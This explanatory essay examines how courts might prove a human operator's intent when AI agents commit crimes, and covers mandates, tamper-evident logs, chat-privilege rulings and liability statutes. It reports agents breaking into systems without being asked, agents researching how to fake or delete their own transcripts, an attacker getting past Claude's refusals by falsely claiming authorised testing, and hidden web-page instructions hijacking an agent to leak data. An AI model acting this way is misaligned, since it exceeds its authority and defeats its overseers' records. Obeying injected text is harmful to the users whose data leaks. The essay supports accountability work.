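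An order to "recon this" is weak evidence of a crime, because an honest security tester might type the same words. The later requests are much stronger evidence. After each break-in, Claude wrote a report that estimated how much money the stolen data could bring in. The attacker obtained a list of ways to profit, including extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. In one session, Claude ranked the victims by potential ransom value in a report titled "Goldmine". A tester might estimate what a breach would cost a client, but would have no obvious reason to rank several clients by how much ransom each might pay.

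OALABS Research remarks that often the only difference between a real test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. Investigators can therefore check a claim of authorisation outside the logs. A real test normally has a contract, a list of the systems the tester may attack, agreed dates and somebody at the company who can confirm them. An operator who really was testing 14 companies should be able to name a contact at each. In this case, the attacker was also using a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer, which no client would have authorised.

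These checks also protect honest testers. A tester might attack the wrong server because a client supplied the wrong address, or rely on a permission letter that turns out to be forged. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, someone who believed they had permission lacks the knowledge that the main access offence requires. Emails with the supposed client would support that defence far better than a sentence in a prompt claiming permission.

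The lie can be evidence of a guilty mind, because people have little reason to invent a client unless they expect the model to refuse if told the truth. Anthropic reported that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude a similar lie. Merely rewording a request is much weaker evidence, because lawful work can also run into policy violations. The OALABS researchers ran into several while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the attacker's logs.

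The recovered logs have weaknesses that a defence lawyer could use. The server's owner collected them, so the prosecution would have to show that nobody had altered them. The logs also mixed two people's work, because the attacker had copied the developer's whole Claude installation, including months of sessions about website design. Anyone who assumed that all the sessions came from one person might have accused the developer of the attacks. Finally, the logs are good evidence that the attacker planned to profit, but they do not confirm that the attacker ever made any money.

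### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's log usually contains the commands the agent ran and the results it received, recorded by the software around the model, along with text the model wrote about what it was doing and why. Investigators can fairly easily check a record that a command ran at 2.14 a.m. against the victim's server logs, but a sentence the model wrote, such as "the user has authorised this", may be false even if nobody has tampered with the log.

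Sometimes an agent's account of its task is wrong because the attacker lied to it. In the 14-company case, the attacker told the agents that the work was an authorised exercise, so it appears as one in their sessions. An agent may also mistake the source of an order. In Case D, the agent might write in its reasoning that the user wanted the list sent to an outside address, when the instruction came from a hidden passage on a web page. A prosecutor who relied on that reasoning alone would accuse the user, who was the hijacker's victim.

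A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs many agents summarise the earlier parts and continue from the summary. If the director wrote "look for a way in that they would be happy with" and the summary shortens this to "look for a way in", an innocent order could look incriminating.

Questioning the agent afterwards does not settle what the operator wanted. The model generates an answer from whatever text it receives, including the investigator's question, and may give a different answer if the investigator repeats or rephrases the question. It has no separate memory of the operator's wishes that a cross-examiner could draw out. An agent could also tamper with its transcript. METR found that agents involved in the Hugging Face intrusion had researched how to fake, edit or delete theirs.

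An agent's description of its orders can still be a useful lead. If its reasoning mentions an order to steal the list, investigators can search for the message containing the order, check which account sent it and see whether the provider's copy matches. Once they have the original message, they hardly need the agent's description.

Providers' own judgements about their customers need similar caution. Anthropic has developed a framework for scoring accounts by risk, with up to 35 points for "threat". The threat score combines the clarity of the user's intent, their technical skill (as graded by Claude) and their efforts to avoid detection. Such a score can help a company decide which accounts to investigate first. A court would need the prompts behind it, because a skilled user with an ambiguous purpose might get as many points as an unskilled user who made a plainly criminal request.

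### Can prosecutors use a person's AI chats?

People often ask chatbots questions they would otherwise ask a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered whether this makes the conversations legally confidential. After learning that he was the target of a fraud investigation, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

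Heppner's lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents. This privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Judge Rakoff disagreed because Claude is not a lawyer, and because the conversations were not confidential: Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

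Heppner's lawyers also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. The judge read the doctrine as protecting a lawyer's thinking, so it didn't cover what Heppner had done on his own. The result might have been different if his lawyers had told him to use Claude, since Claude might then have counted as something like their assistant.

A jury later convicted Heppner of securities fraud and other crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The ruling allowed the government to read the documents, but that doesn't mean they helped to convict him. Law360's *USA v. Heppner* reports that the judge had suggested that using them at trial could be problematic.

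Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes two other federal courts that gave more protection to people representing themselves in civil cases. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the judge refused to make a woman hand over material about her use of AI in the case. The judge reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so she had not disclosed anything to an opponent by using one. The court in *Morgan v. V2X* also protected a self-represented litigant's preparatory work but ordered him to reveal which AI tool he had used. Neither court decided what happens when someone with a lawyer uses AI on their own initiative in a civil case.

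This disagreement would do little to help the director in Case A. All three rulings concerned people preparing for legal proceedings, whereas the director was telling an agent to break into a computer. Even a conversation with a real lawyer loses attorney-client privilege in the United States if the client is using the lawyer's advice to commit a crime. The rulings matter more for what the director types afterwards, such as "Can they prove that I ordered this?"

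Prosecutors in Sydney want to use a man's ChatGPT conversations as evidence, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). They allege that he used ChatGPT to write software that downloaded almost 9,000 sensitive documents from a court website. He has pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data. The prosecution told the judge that no Australian court had yet considered using generative AI to prove motive.

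His lawyer indicated that the defence might not dispute some of the alleged conduct, which would leave his state of mind at issue. The lawyer suggested that the prosecution must prove he knew his access was unauthorised, and that recklessness is not enough. The court also heard that he was trying to help a friend through bankruptcy proceedings. That may explain why he wanted documents, but it doesn't show whether he thought he was allowed to take them.

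According to the defence, the man asked ChatGPT whether what had been done was unauthorised or a crime. This question could help either side, because it suggests that he suspected a problem, but a person who already knew the answer might not have asked. If ChatGPT told him that the downloads were illegal and he carried on, the conversation would be strong evidence that he knew. It would be much weaker evidence of what he knew during the downloads if he asked only after they had finished.

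Prosecutors also allege that he asked for "coaching" on what to say to the police and sought legal advice from ChatGPT after the website blocked his login. Innocent people worry about police interviews too, so these requests are weak evidence of guilt on their own. The block could matter more, because a person who keeps looking for a way in after losing access has been clearly warned. The defence estimated that the proposed exhibits ran to at least 10,000 pages. In that much material, either side could find a sentence that helps its case, so the judge would need to read it in context.

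Chats are useful as evidence only if they still exist. In May 2025, in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would normally have deleted. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty from 26 September 2025, but required OpenAI to keep data it had already set aside. OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

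In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes a further order in March for 88 million output logs. These logs can help show whether ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, but an anonymised sample is little use for proving what one customer wanted.

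Investigators therefore cannot assume that the copyright case has preserved an old prompt. American law lets them require communications and data storage companies to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or court order, and they can renew the request. This works only if they know which company to ask and reach it before it deletes the records.

### Inferring intent from the agent's behaviour

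If the prompts have disappeared, a court might try to infer the operator's purpose from what the agent did. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method. The court would examine how the AI system pursued goals, as a proxy for intent; how it predicted outcomes, as a proxy for foresight; and what safety measures it had, as a proxy for reasonable care. It would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use it to trace and divide responsibility among the humans.

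Mukherjee and Chang call their method a legal fiction and do not claim that the software is conscious or blameworthy. They argue that the method can reveal human choices because training shapes an AI system to imitate human decision-making. In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Much like the director's question in Case C, the user's general request does not show that the user knew about the copying.

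The four versions of the customer list theft show how far goal-directed behaviour can stand in for human intent.

| Case | What the agent visibly worked towards | What the director wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Copying the customer list | The customer list |
| B | Copying the list and wiping the order records | The customer list |
| C | Breaking in to learn what customers wanted | An answer, but no break-in |
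| D | Sending the list to a third party | An answer, but no break-in |

The agent's behaviour matches the director's intention only in Case A. The graph should help with Case D because it would show the hijacker, but only if investigators had already found the hidden instructions. The Hugging Face intrusion is a real example of the difficulty in Case C.

The other two parts of the method are more promising. Evidence that the director had removed the agent's safety limits, or that the agent had predicted a break-in and told the director about it, could help prove recklessness. Recklessness is also closer to Mukherjee and Chang's examples, which include a self-driving car collision, a biased hiring program and algorithmic price-fixing. None of these involves a person accused of giving an agent a criminal goal.

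Gervais and Nay give a different reason for attributing an agent's apparent purpose to a human. They argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts already recognise it without examining anyone's private thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm had to honour it even though he said he had been joking. American law also recognises contracts that software makes without human review, because the decision to use the software for business supplies the necessary intent, and companies can be guilty of crimes even though they have no minds.

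The contract cases are a poor guide to criminal guilt. The court held Zehmer to his words because the buyer had reasonably relied on them, without needing to decide whether he was lying about the joke. In a prosecution for theft, a genuine joke would matter a great deal. Gervais and Nay accept that intent has a different role in criminal law, where it separates deliberate wrongdoing from accidents, and they do not suggest applying the existing rules unchanged. But inferring from evidence that the director intended a break-in is very different from treating the director as if they had. The second approach is easier to defend when it makes a company pay than when it sends a person to prison.

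Their experiments tested whether agents could keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures and devise negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. They conclude that the results illustrate the gap between what a person first tells the system to do and what it eventually does. The wider that gap is, the less can be inferred about an operator from the agent's persistence or ingenuity.

Experiments could be more useful if investigators ran them on the agent in the case. They could put the same model in an isolated copy of the rival's network, give it the director's files, tools and prompt, and repeat the task 100 times. They could then remove one instruction, such as "do not take no for an answer", and run the task another 100 times. If the agent broke in 80 times with the instruction and twice without it, the instruction probably made a break-in more likely. If the numbers were about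 the same, something else would have to explain the break-ins, perhaps the model's training or the task itself.

The provider might have withdrawn the original model by then, and an agent may behave differently in an artificial network. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only what the instructions tended to cause. It would be much stronger evidence against the director if their own records showed that they had run similar tests, seen the break-ins and kept the sentence in.

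## Can the purpose be put on record before the agent acts?

Prompts and logs help a court only if somebody kept them and can show that nobody altered them. Several groups of engineers want operators to create better evidence before an agent starts work. In their schemes, the operator signs a machine-readable mandate, which a website, shop or bank checks before dealing with the agent. The mandate lists the agent's permissions, its limits and sometimes a stated goal, so a court would still have to infer what the operator wanted.

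### Authenticated delegation

Many people give an agent their password so that it can use an account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises against this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its security specialists, explains that sharing passwords leaves gaps in accountability because the agent can impersonate its user. The account's records may look the same whether the user or the agent acted.

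South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed an alternative. Authenticated delegation lets a website verify that its visitor is an AI agent, which person the agent is acting for, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". Suppose the sales director wants an agent to search a database that the firm subscribes to:

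1. The director logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed digital record, or token, about the director.
2. The director registers the agent, which gets a token of its own. This contains a unique identifier and perhaps a description of the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. The director signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and can list the agent's permissions, an expiry date and a summary of its goal.
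4. The agent presents these tokens to the database, which checks them and allows only the actions on the list.

The goal summary is the closest thing to a record of purpose, but it is optional, and South and colleagues suggest it mainly to help websites direct agents to the right service. They trust limits on resources, such as files, tools and accounts, more than limits on tasks. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only. Deciding whether an agent's next step counts as "market research" usually takes a language model, which can misinterpret the rule or be tricked. In South and colleagues' example, a user writes that the agent may use the "projectAlpha" folders but no financial ones, a language model translates the sentence into formal rules, and the user checks the translation.

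Resource limits could have prevented the harm in Case D, where a web page with hidden instructions led the agent to send the customer list to a third party. If the firm's email system had let the agent write only to colleagues, it would have blocked the message. Resource limits would have been less effective in Case C, because an agent that breaks into a rival's server bypasses the permission check. The token would still show that the director had given the agent access only to the subscription database.

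Permissions that were sensible at the start of a job may not suit what the agent is doing an hour later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that delegation needs rules to maintain its limits as the work changes. One system it covers, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of each session so it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. For example, a firm might let an agent read customer records and send emails, but not email an outsider just after reading the records.

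### A mandate for one purchase

Payment companies have a practical reason to want mandates. The introduction to AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, explains that existing payment systems are designed for a human clicking "buy" on a trusted website. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, Google announced the protocol on 16 September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. The original design included an "intent mandate", which *Agents of Commerce* describes as a set of rules for a purchase, such as price limits, timing and the item's attributes.

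Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. This version has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits in advance, much as the intent mandate did, and a closed one approves a specific purchase.

Suppose the director wants a market report for no more than £300 by Friday, and leaves the agent to find one. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

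1. The agent drafts the open mandates, with the type of report, the price limit and the deadline. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a payment app, shows the limits to the director, who approves them. The protocol forbids this screen to rely on a language model.
3. The agent finds a report for £240, and the seller signs a record of the item and its price.
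4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the seller's record. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data.
5. The company that supplies the payment details checks the Payment Mandate, and the seller checks the Checkout Mandate. If the purchase is within the director's limits, the sale goes ahead and the agent receives receipts.

In a later dispute, each record would prove something different.

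| Record | Who signs or issues it | What it later helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The director, or a trusted agent provider | The limits in force before the agent chose a report |
| Checkout record | The seller | What the seller offered and at what price |
| Closed mandates | The agent, using its own key | Which offer the agent accepted |
| Receipts | The seller and its payment processor | Whether they accepted the mandates |

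If the agent had bought a £900 report, the records would show that it had exceeded its instructions and that somebody had failed to check them. If it had bought the £240 report, the director could hardly claim it acted without permission.

The director's signature may be weaker evidence than it looks. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, notes that a trusted agent provider can sign with a key it holds instead of the user's credential. The mandate then shows that the provider vouched for the director's approval, so a court might also want to see the provider's login records. The agent also writes the first draft of the mandate, so the director may have approved a poor summary of what they asked for. The specification does not set out how long anyone must keep these records or how a court would obtain them.

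In the original mandate, "intent" meant an instruction to buy something, which is much narrower than intent in criminal law. In Krook's terrorism example, mandates could accurately record each lawful errand without mentioning the attack. If one person had signed them all, investigators could connect the errands, though card records might already let them do that.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes two protocols that other companies have developed for different parts of the same transaction. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how agents check out, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. Researchers have also proposed an addition to AP2 that makes each mandate usable only once. *Provable Authority* proposes checking an agent's authority against an organisation's official record of who may approve what. That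 could stop a purchase by a director who had no right to spend the firm's money.

### Tamper-evident logs

An agent's mandate shows what it was allowed to do, and a log records its actions. Anyone who controls an ordinary log file can rewrite it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable because each entry's fingerprint is calculated partly from the previous entry's.

A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint (zero for the first entry) by 7, adds the number of letters in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose somebody later changes the first entry from "Order: copy list" to "Order: study market".

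| Entry | Letters | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Order: copy list" | 13 (16 after the change) | 13 | 16 |
| "Login blocked" | 12 | 03 | 24 |
| "List copied" | 10 | 31 | 78 |

The last two entries have not changed, but their fingerprints have. A director who controlled the log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the software should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as the provider. If the outsider received 31 on Tuesday evening and the log now produces 78 for the same entry, somebody has altered the log since then.

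"Order: read news" also has 13 letters, so substituting it would leave every fingerprint in this toy example the same. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, to make it impractical to find a substitute with the same fingerprint.

A chain like this would have strengthened the logs in the 14-company hacking case, but it would not have shown whether the entries were true, because a chain also preserves an agent's mistakes. The software that writes the log should also be out of the agent's reach, since agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had researched how to fake or delete their transcripts. A chain covers only the work that somebody sends through it, so the director could run the theft on a second agent with no log.

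### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for selecting job applicants, systems for assessing people's credit, and safety components in products such as machinery. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help people notice risks and monitor how the system is working.

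Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market, and a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses it professionally. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

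Even then, the rules would rarely capture a criminal's purpose. The Act relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold as an office assistant keeps that intended purpose even when the director uses it to steal a customer list. A deployer who turns the agent into a high-risk system, for example by using it to rank job applicants, takes on the provider's duties. But theft is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a deployer who used the agent to steal would not take on those duties.

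### Texas's bans on intent

Texas law addresses people's intentions for AI more directly. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. It also bans systems deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and those whose sole intended use is to produce child sexual abuse material or certain sexual deepfakes. Under the discrimination ban, unequal results alone do not prove intent.

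The director in Case A would probably not break this law, because the agent committed the theft itself and nobody encouraged a person to do it. An operator who sent out an agent to recruit a human hacker would be much more likely to break it.

The state attorney general, who enforces the Act, can demand a high-level description of a system's purpose, intended use and benefits after receiving a complaint through an official website. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* explains that a single complaint is enough and that the attorney general does not have to establish reasonable suspicion. But the complaint must come from a consumer, which the Act defines as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context. The rival firm could not complain as a business, though a customer whose details were on the stolen list might be able to.

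A description that an operator writes after a complaint, perhaps with a lawyer's help, is weak evidence of what they wanted beforehand. The attorney general can also ask for other documents that the investigation reasonably needs, and an old prompt or mandate that contradicted the new description would be much stronger evidence.

The attorney general must give the person 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A court can then impose civil penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the person could have corrected, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not be corrected. A past intention to encourage a crime seems hard to correct, so violations of that ban may often carry the higher penalties.

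### Work by NIST and Singapore

NIST is working on standards that would make these records more consistent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to keep tamper-proof logs of actions and intent. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans to use them in a project that demonstrates how to identify and authorise agents.

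The project will start with agents inside businesses, where the business can control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues left "external agents from untrusted sources" out of this first effort. That is a sensible start, but to the rival, the director's agent is one of those external agents.

Singapore has concentrated on how organisations should manage agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement from January, describes guidance that keeps humans ultimately accountable. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to choose significant points at which a person must approve the next step. A May update added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems and third-party agents, among other topics, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates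 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

A firm that followed this framework would have records of who approved what. The framework is for organisations that want to use agents responsibly, so it gives a criminal no reason to keep such records.

### If the operator lies

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that criminals will lie. The director in Case A could sign a mandate for "market research" and order the theft through another account. Supporters can reply that a false declaration, like a hacker's claim to be testing security, becomes evidence once investigators discover the truth.

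This reply depends on other evidence. A mandate for market research is false only if the director wanted something else, which is what the prosecution is trying to prove. If investigators find the order to steal the list, the false mandate strengthens the case. Without that order, the mandate may help the director by serving as proof of an innocent purpose.

Specific declarations are easier to disprove than vague ones. "Research into competitors' customers" is arguably true in all four versions of the theft, but "the agent will visit only public web pages" is hard to reconcile with a folder of stolen passwords the director gave the agent. A scheme designed to produce useful evidence would therefore have operators state which systems the agent would use and whose data it would collect, and would give less weight to a general statement of purpose.

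Governments might go further and require everyone to declare an agent's purpose. In the United States, this could conflict with the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protected a gambler from conviction for failing to register and pay a gambling tax, because registering would have exposed him to prosecution. An operator with a criminal purpose could argue similarly against having to declare it. That argument would probably not excuse a false declaration. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Court upheld the conviction of a union officer who had falsely denied Communist affiliations in a sworn statement, and did not need to decide whether the government had been entitled to demand the statement.

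Honest operators have more to gain. In Case C, an intact log and a mandate limited to public sources would support the director's claim that nobody ordered a break-in. In Case D, the log could show that the agent read the hidden instructions just before it sent the list. These records would not settle whether the director had been reckless, and they might show that the director ignored a warning.

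An approval also means little if people give it without reading the request. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user clicks "allow" by reflex. If the director approved 200 requests that week, and the 143rd mentioned the rival's database, that approval would be poor evidence that the director wanted the agent to access it. A prosecutor would need more, such as a reply from the director that discussed the database.

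### If the operator keeps no record

Other criminals will stay outside the schemes, for instance by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Supporters can reply that if honest operators keep records, not having one becomes suspicious.

A missing mandate is more suspicious when more honest operators use mandates. Suppose one in every 1,000 agents that contact a company is malicious, and 90% of the malicious ones carry no mandate.

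| Honest agents that carry a mandate | Chance that an agent without one is malicious |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 47% |

At 20% participation, the company can infer almost nothing from a missing mandate. At 99%, it might reasonably refuse the agent or check it more carefully, although about eleven in twelve of the agents it turned away would be harmless. Participation is far below that level, and even 99.9% would leave far too much doubt for a criminal conviction. Some people will always lack a record for innocent reasons, such as using old software, valuing their privacy or having deleted the file when they no longer needed it.

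The argument works better for services that can require a mandate, such as banks and cloud companies. A criminal who needs these services must then lie, borrow somebody else's credentials or find a less careful supplier. Each of these may leave evidence, but if the criminal borrowed credentials, the evidence could lead first to their owner.

### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

A system that records every agent's purpose would also record a great deal about law-abiding people. Someone might use an agent to find an abortion clinic, a divorce lawyer or a trade union. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider in their scheme could track a person's agents across services and build a detailed profile.

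Engineers can reduce this risk by having the identity provider give each website a different pseudonym for the same person, which makes it harder for websites to combine their records. South and colleagues also describe credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs and do not depend on a single identity provider. AP2 similarly requires shopping agents to disclose only the parts of an open mandate that the other party needs to check. But the better these methods hide a person, the more steps investigators may need to identify an operator who has committed a crime.

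Storage is the cheapest part of keeping logs. Suppose a firm's agents do 1,000 jobs a day and each job produces 50 megabytes of logs. Six months of logs would take up about nine terabytes and cost $180 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. The firm would spend much more on protecting the logs, searching them and removing personal data. Some logs are dangerous to keep at all because, as NIST points out, they often contain unprotected access keys. An intruder could use those keys to impersonate the firm's agents.

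Keeping logs longer helps victims who discover a crime late. If the rival learned of the theft after eight months, a firm that kept logs for only six might have nothing left to give the police. Keeping everyone's logs for years would solve that problem, but it would reduce the privacy of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

A hash chain is a partial compromise. The operator could keep the log, while an outside body kept only its hashes (digital fingerprints) without seeing the contents. If the police obtained the log with a warrant, they could use the hashes to check that nobody had altered it. The operator could still delete the log, but the hashes would show that it had existed.

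## Can a defendant say that the AI did it?

A defendant who says "the AI did it" may be claiming that the agent chose the harm by itself, that a third party hijacked it, or that the agent is the real offender and deserves the punishment. The sales director could truthfully make the first claim in Case C, where nobody asked for a break-in, and the second in Case D. In Case A the director ordered the theft, so the third claim is the only one the director could honestly make.

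### The agent acted on its own

The best-known attempt to blame an AI system is Air Canada's defense in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

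The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, repeats a news report that Air Canada called its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but the phrase comes from the tribunal's summary of the airline's position. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes more of the decision. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

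California has since ruled out this kind of argument in civil cases. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise any other defence, and argue that somebody else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts stresses that this is not strict liability, because the plaintiff still has to prove their case.

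The bill's supporters wanted to settle the question before AI companies could spend years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out in a letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), that an injured person cannot recover money from an AI system, which has no bank account or insurance. It compared AI companies to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog.

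Technology industry groups opposed early versions of the bill. TechNet feared that it would create strict liability. Chamber of Progress complained that it restricted defendants' arguments before legislators had worked out when people should be able to sue. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that judges might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate then added a subsection protecting evidence on all three, and the opposition ended, according to the Children's Advocacy Institute. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

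That amendment weakened the bill considerably. An earlier legislative analysis, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, predicted that defendants would argue that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, and called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The final text allows that argument. A defendant cannot argue that the agent did something by itself, but can argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do it. The two arguments are similar, but the permitted one depends more on evidence, and would fail if the director had already watched the agent break into two other companies.

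The new section may have little practical effect. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and the Assembly committee doubted that it would work in California even without the bill. No court appears to have applied the section yet.

Suppose the rival sued the director in California over each version of the theft.

| Case | What the director could not argue | What the director could still argue |
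|---|---|---|
| A | The agent chose how to break in | Very little, because the director ordered the break-in |
| B | The agent wiped the order records by itself | Nobody could have foreseen the damage |
| C | The agent decided to break in by itself | Nobody could have foreseen a break-in, and the director had taken reasonable care |
| D | The agent sent the list away by itself | The hijacker caused the harm or was mostly at fault |

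The section matters most in Case C, but the rival would still need a claim it could prove. It might succeed in negligence by showing that the director gave an agent powerful tools, a vague goal and no supervision. A claim under the CFAA would be much harder, because California's law removes a defence but the rival would still have to prove the intentional access that the Act requires. A state law also could not limit the defences to a federal claim.

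In Case D, blaming the hijacker might not save the director much money. California courts divide damages for pain and suffering according to each person's share of the fault, but someone who was only 10% to blame may still have to pay all of a victim's financial losses. If someone found the hijacker, the director could then try to recover some of the money from them.

None of this applies to criminal trials, where "the agent did it by itself" is usually a way of denying that the defendant had the required state of mind. In Case C, it would be true. California could not simply extend its civil rule to these trials. The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so if an offence requires intention, the defendant must be free to dispute it. Legislators would have to change the offence itself. Senators Hawley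 and Murphy want to do this with a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Utah has a rule for consumer protection cases and another for criminal cases. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) bars businesses from answering a consumer protection claim by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". That would cover a chatbot that misled customers about fares. The same legislation introduced the criminal rule, which is now in the Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). Under that rule, a person who commits an offence with the help of generative AI, or who "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" the AI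 to commit it, may be guilty of the offence.

The criminal rule fits Case A better than the doctrine of innocent agency does, because the rule doesn't require a person to carry out the crime. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* was right to call the loophole "potential", since prosecutors elsewhere can already treat the agent as the director's tool. In Case C, a prosecutor might argue that the director had "otherwise" caused the break-in, but the argument would be weak, because "intentionally" probably applies to causing as well as prompting, and the hacking offence would separately require a guilty mind.

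### A third party hijacked the agent

Long before AI agents existed, defendants claimed that their computers had been hijacked. In September 2001, an attack from Aaron Caffrey's computer disrupted the systems of the Port of Houston. British prosecutors alleged that Caffrey, a teenager from Dorset, had been trying to knock another chatroom user offline, and that the port's server had been caught up in the attack. Caffrey said somebody else had taken control of his computer with a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. Investigators found attack software on the computer but no Trojan. Caffrey replied that the Trojan could have deleted itself. In October 2003, a jury in London acquitted him.

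The jury did not have to give reasons, so nobody knows whether it believed Caffrey or was merely unsure of his guilt, either of which was enough for an acquittal. Julian Green, a Devon man accused of possessing indecent images of children, had better evidence, because an expert found several Trojans on his computer. A court cleared him the same year.

A defendant who claims that somebody hijacked their agent does not have to prove it. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the House of Lords held that the prosecution must prove the defendant's guilt, and a claim of hijacking is a denial of guilt. In practice, the defendant needs to point to something that makes the claim believable, because a jury is unlikely to doubt a strong case because of a bare possibility. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was responsible. The rule is less generous to defendants in civil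 cases. In California, for example, a defendant who wants to shift some of the fault to an absent hijacker must prove that the hijacker was at fault.

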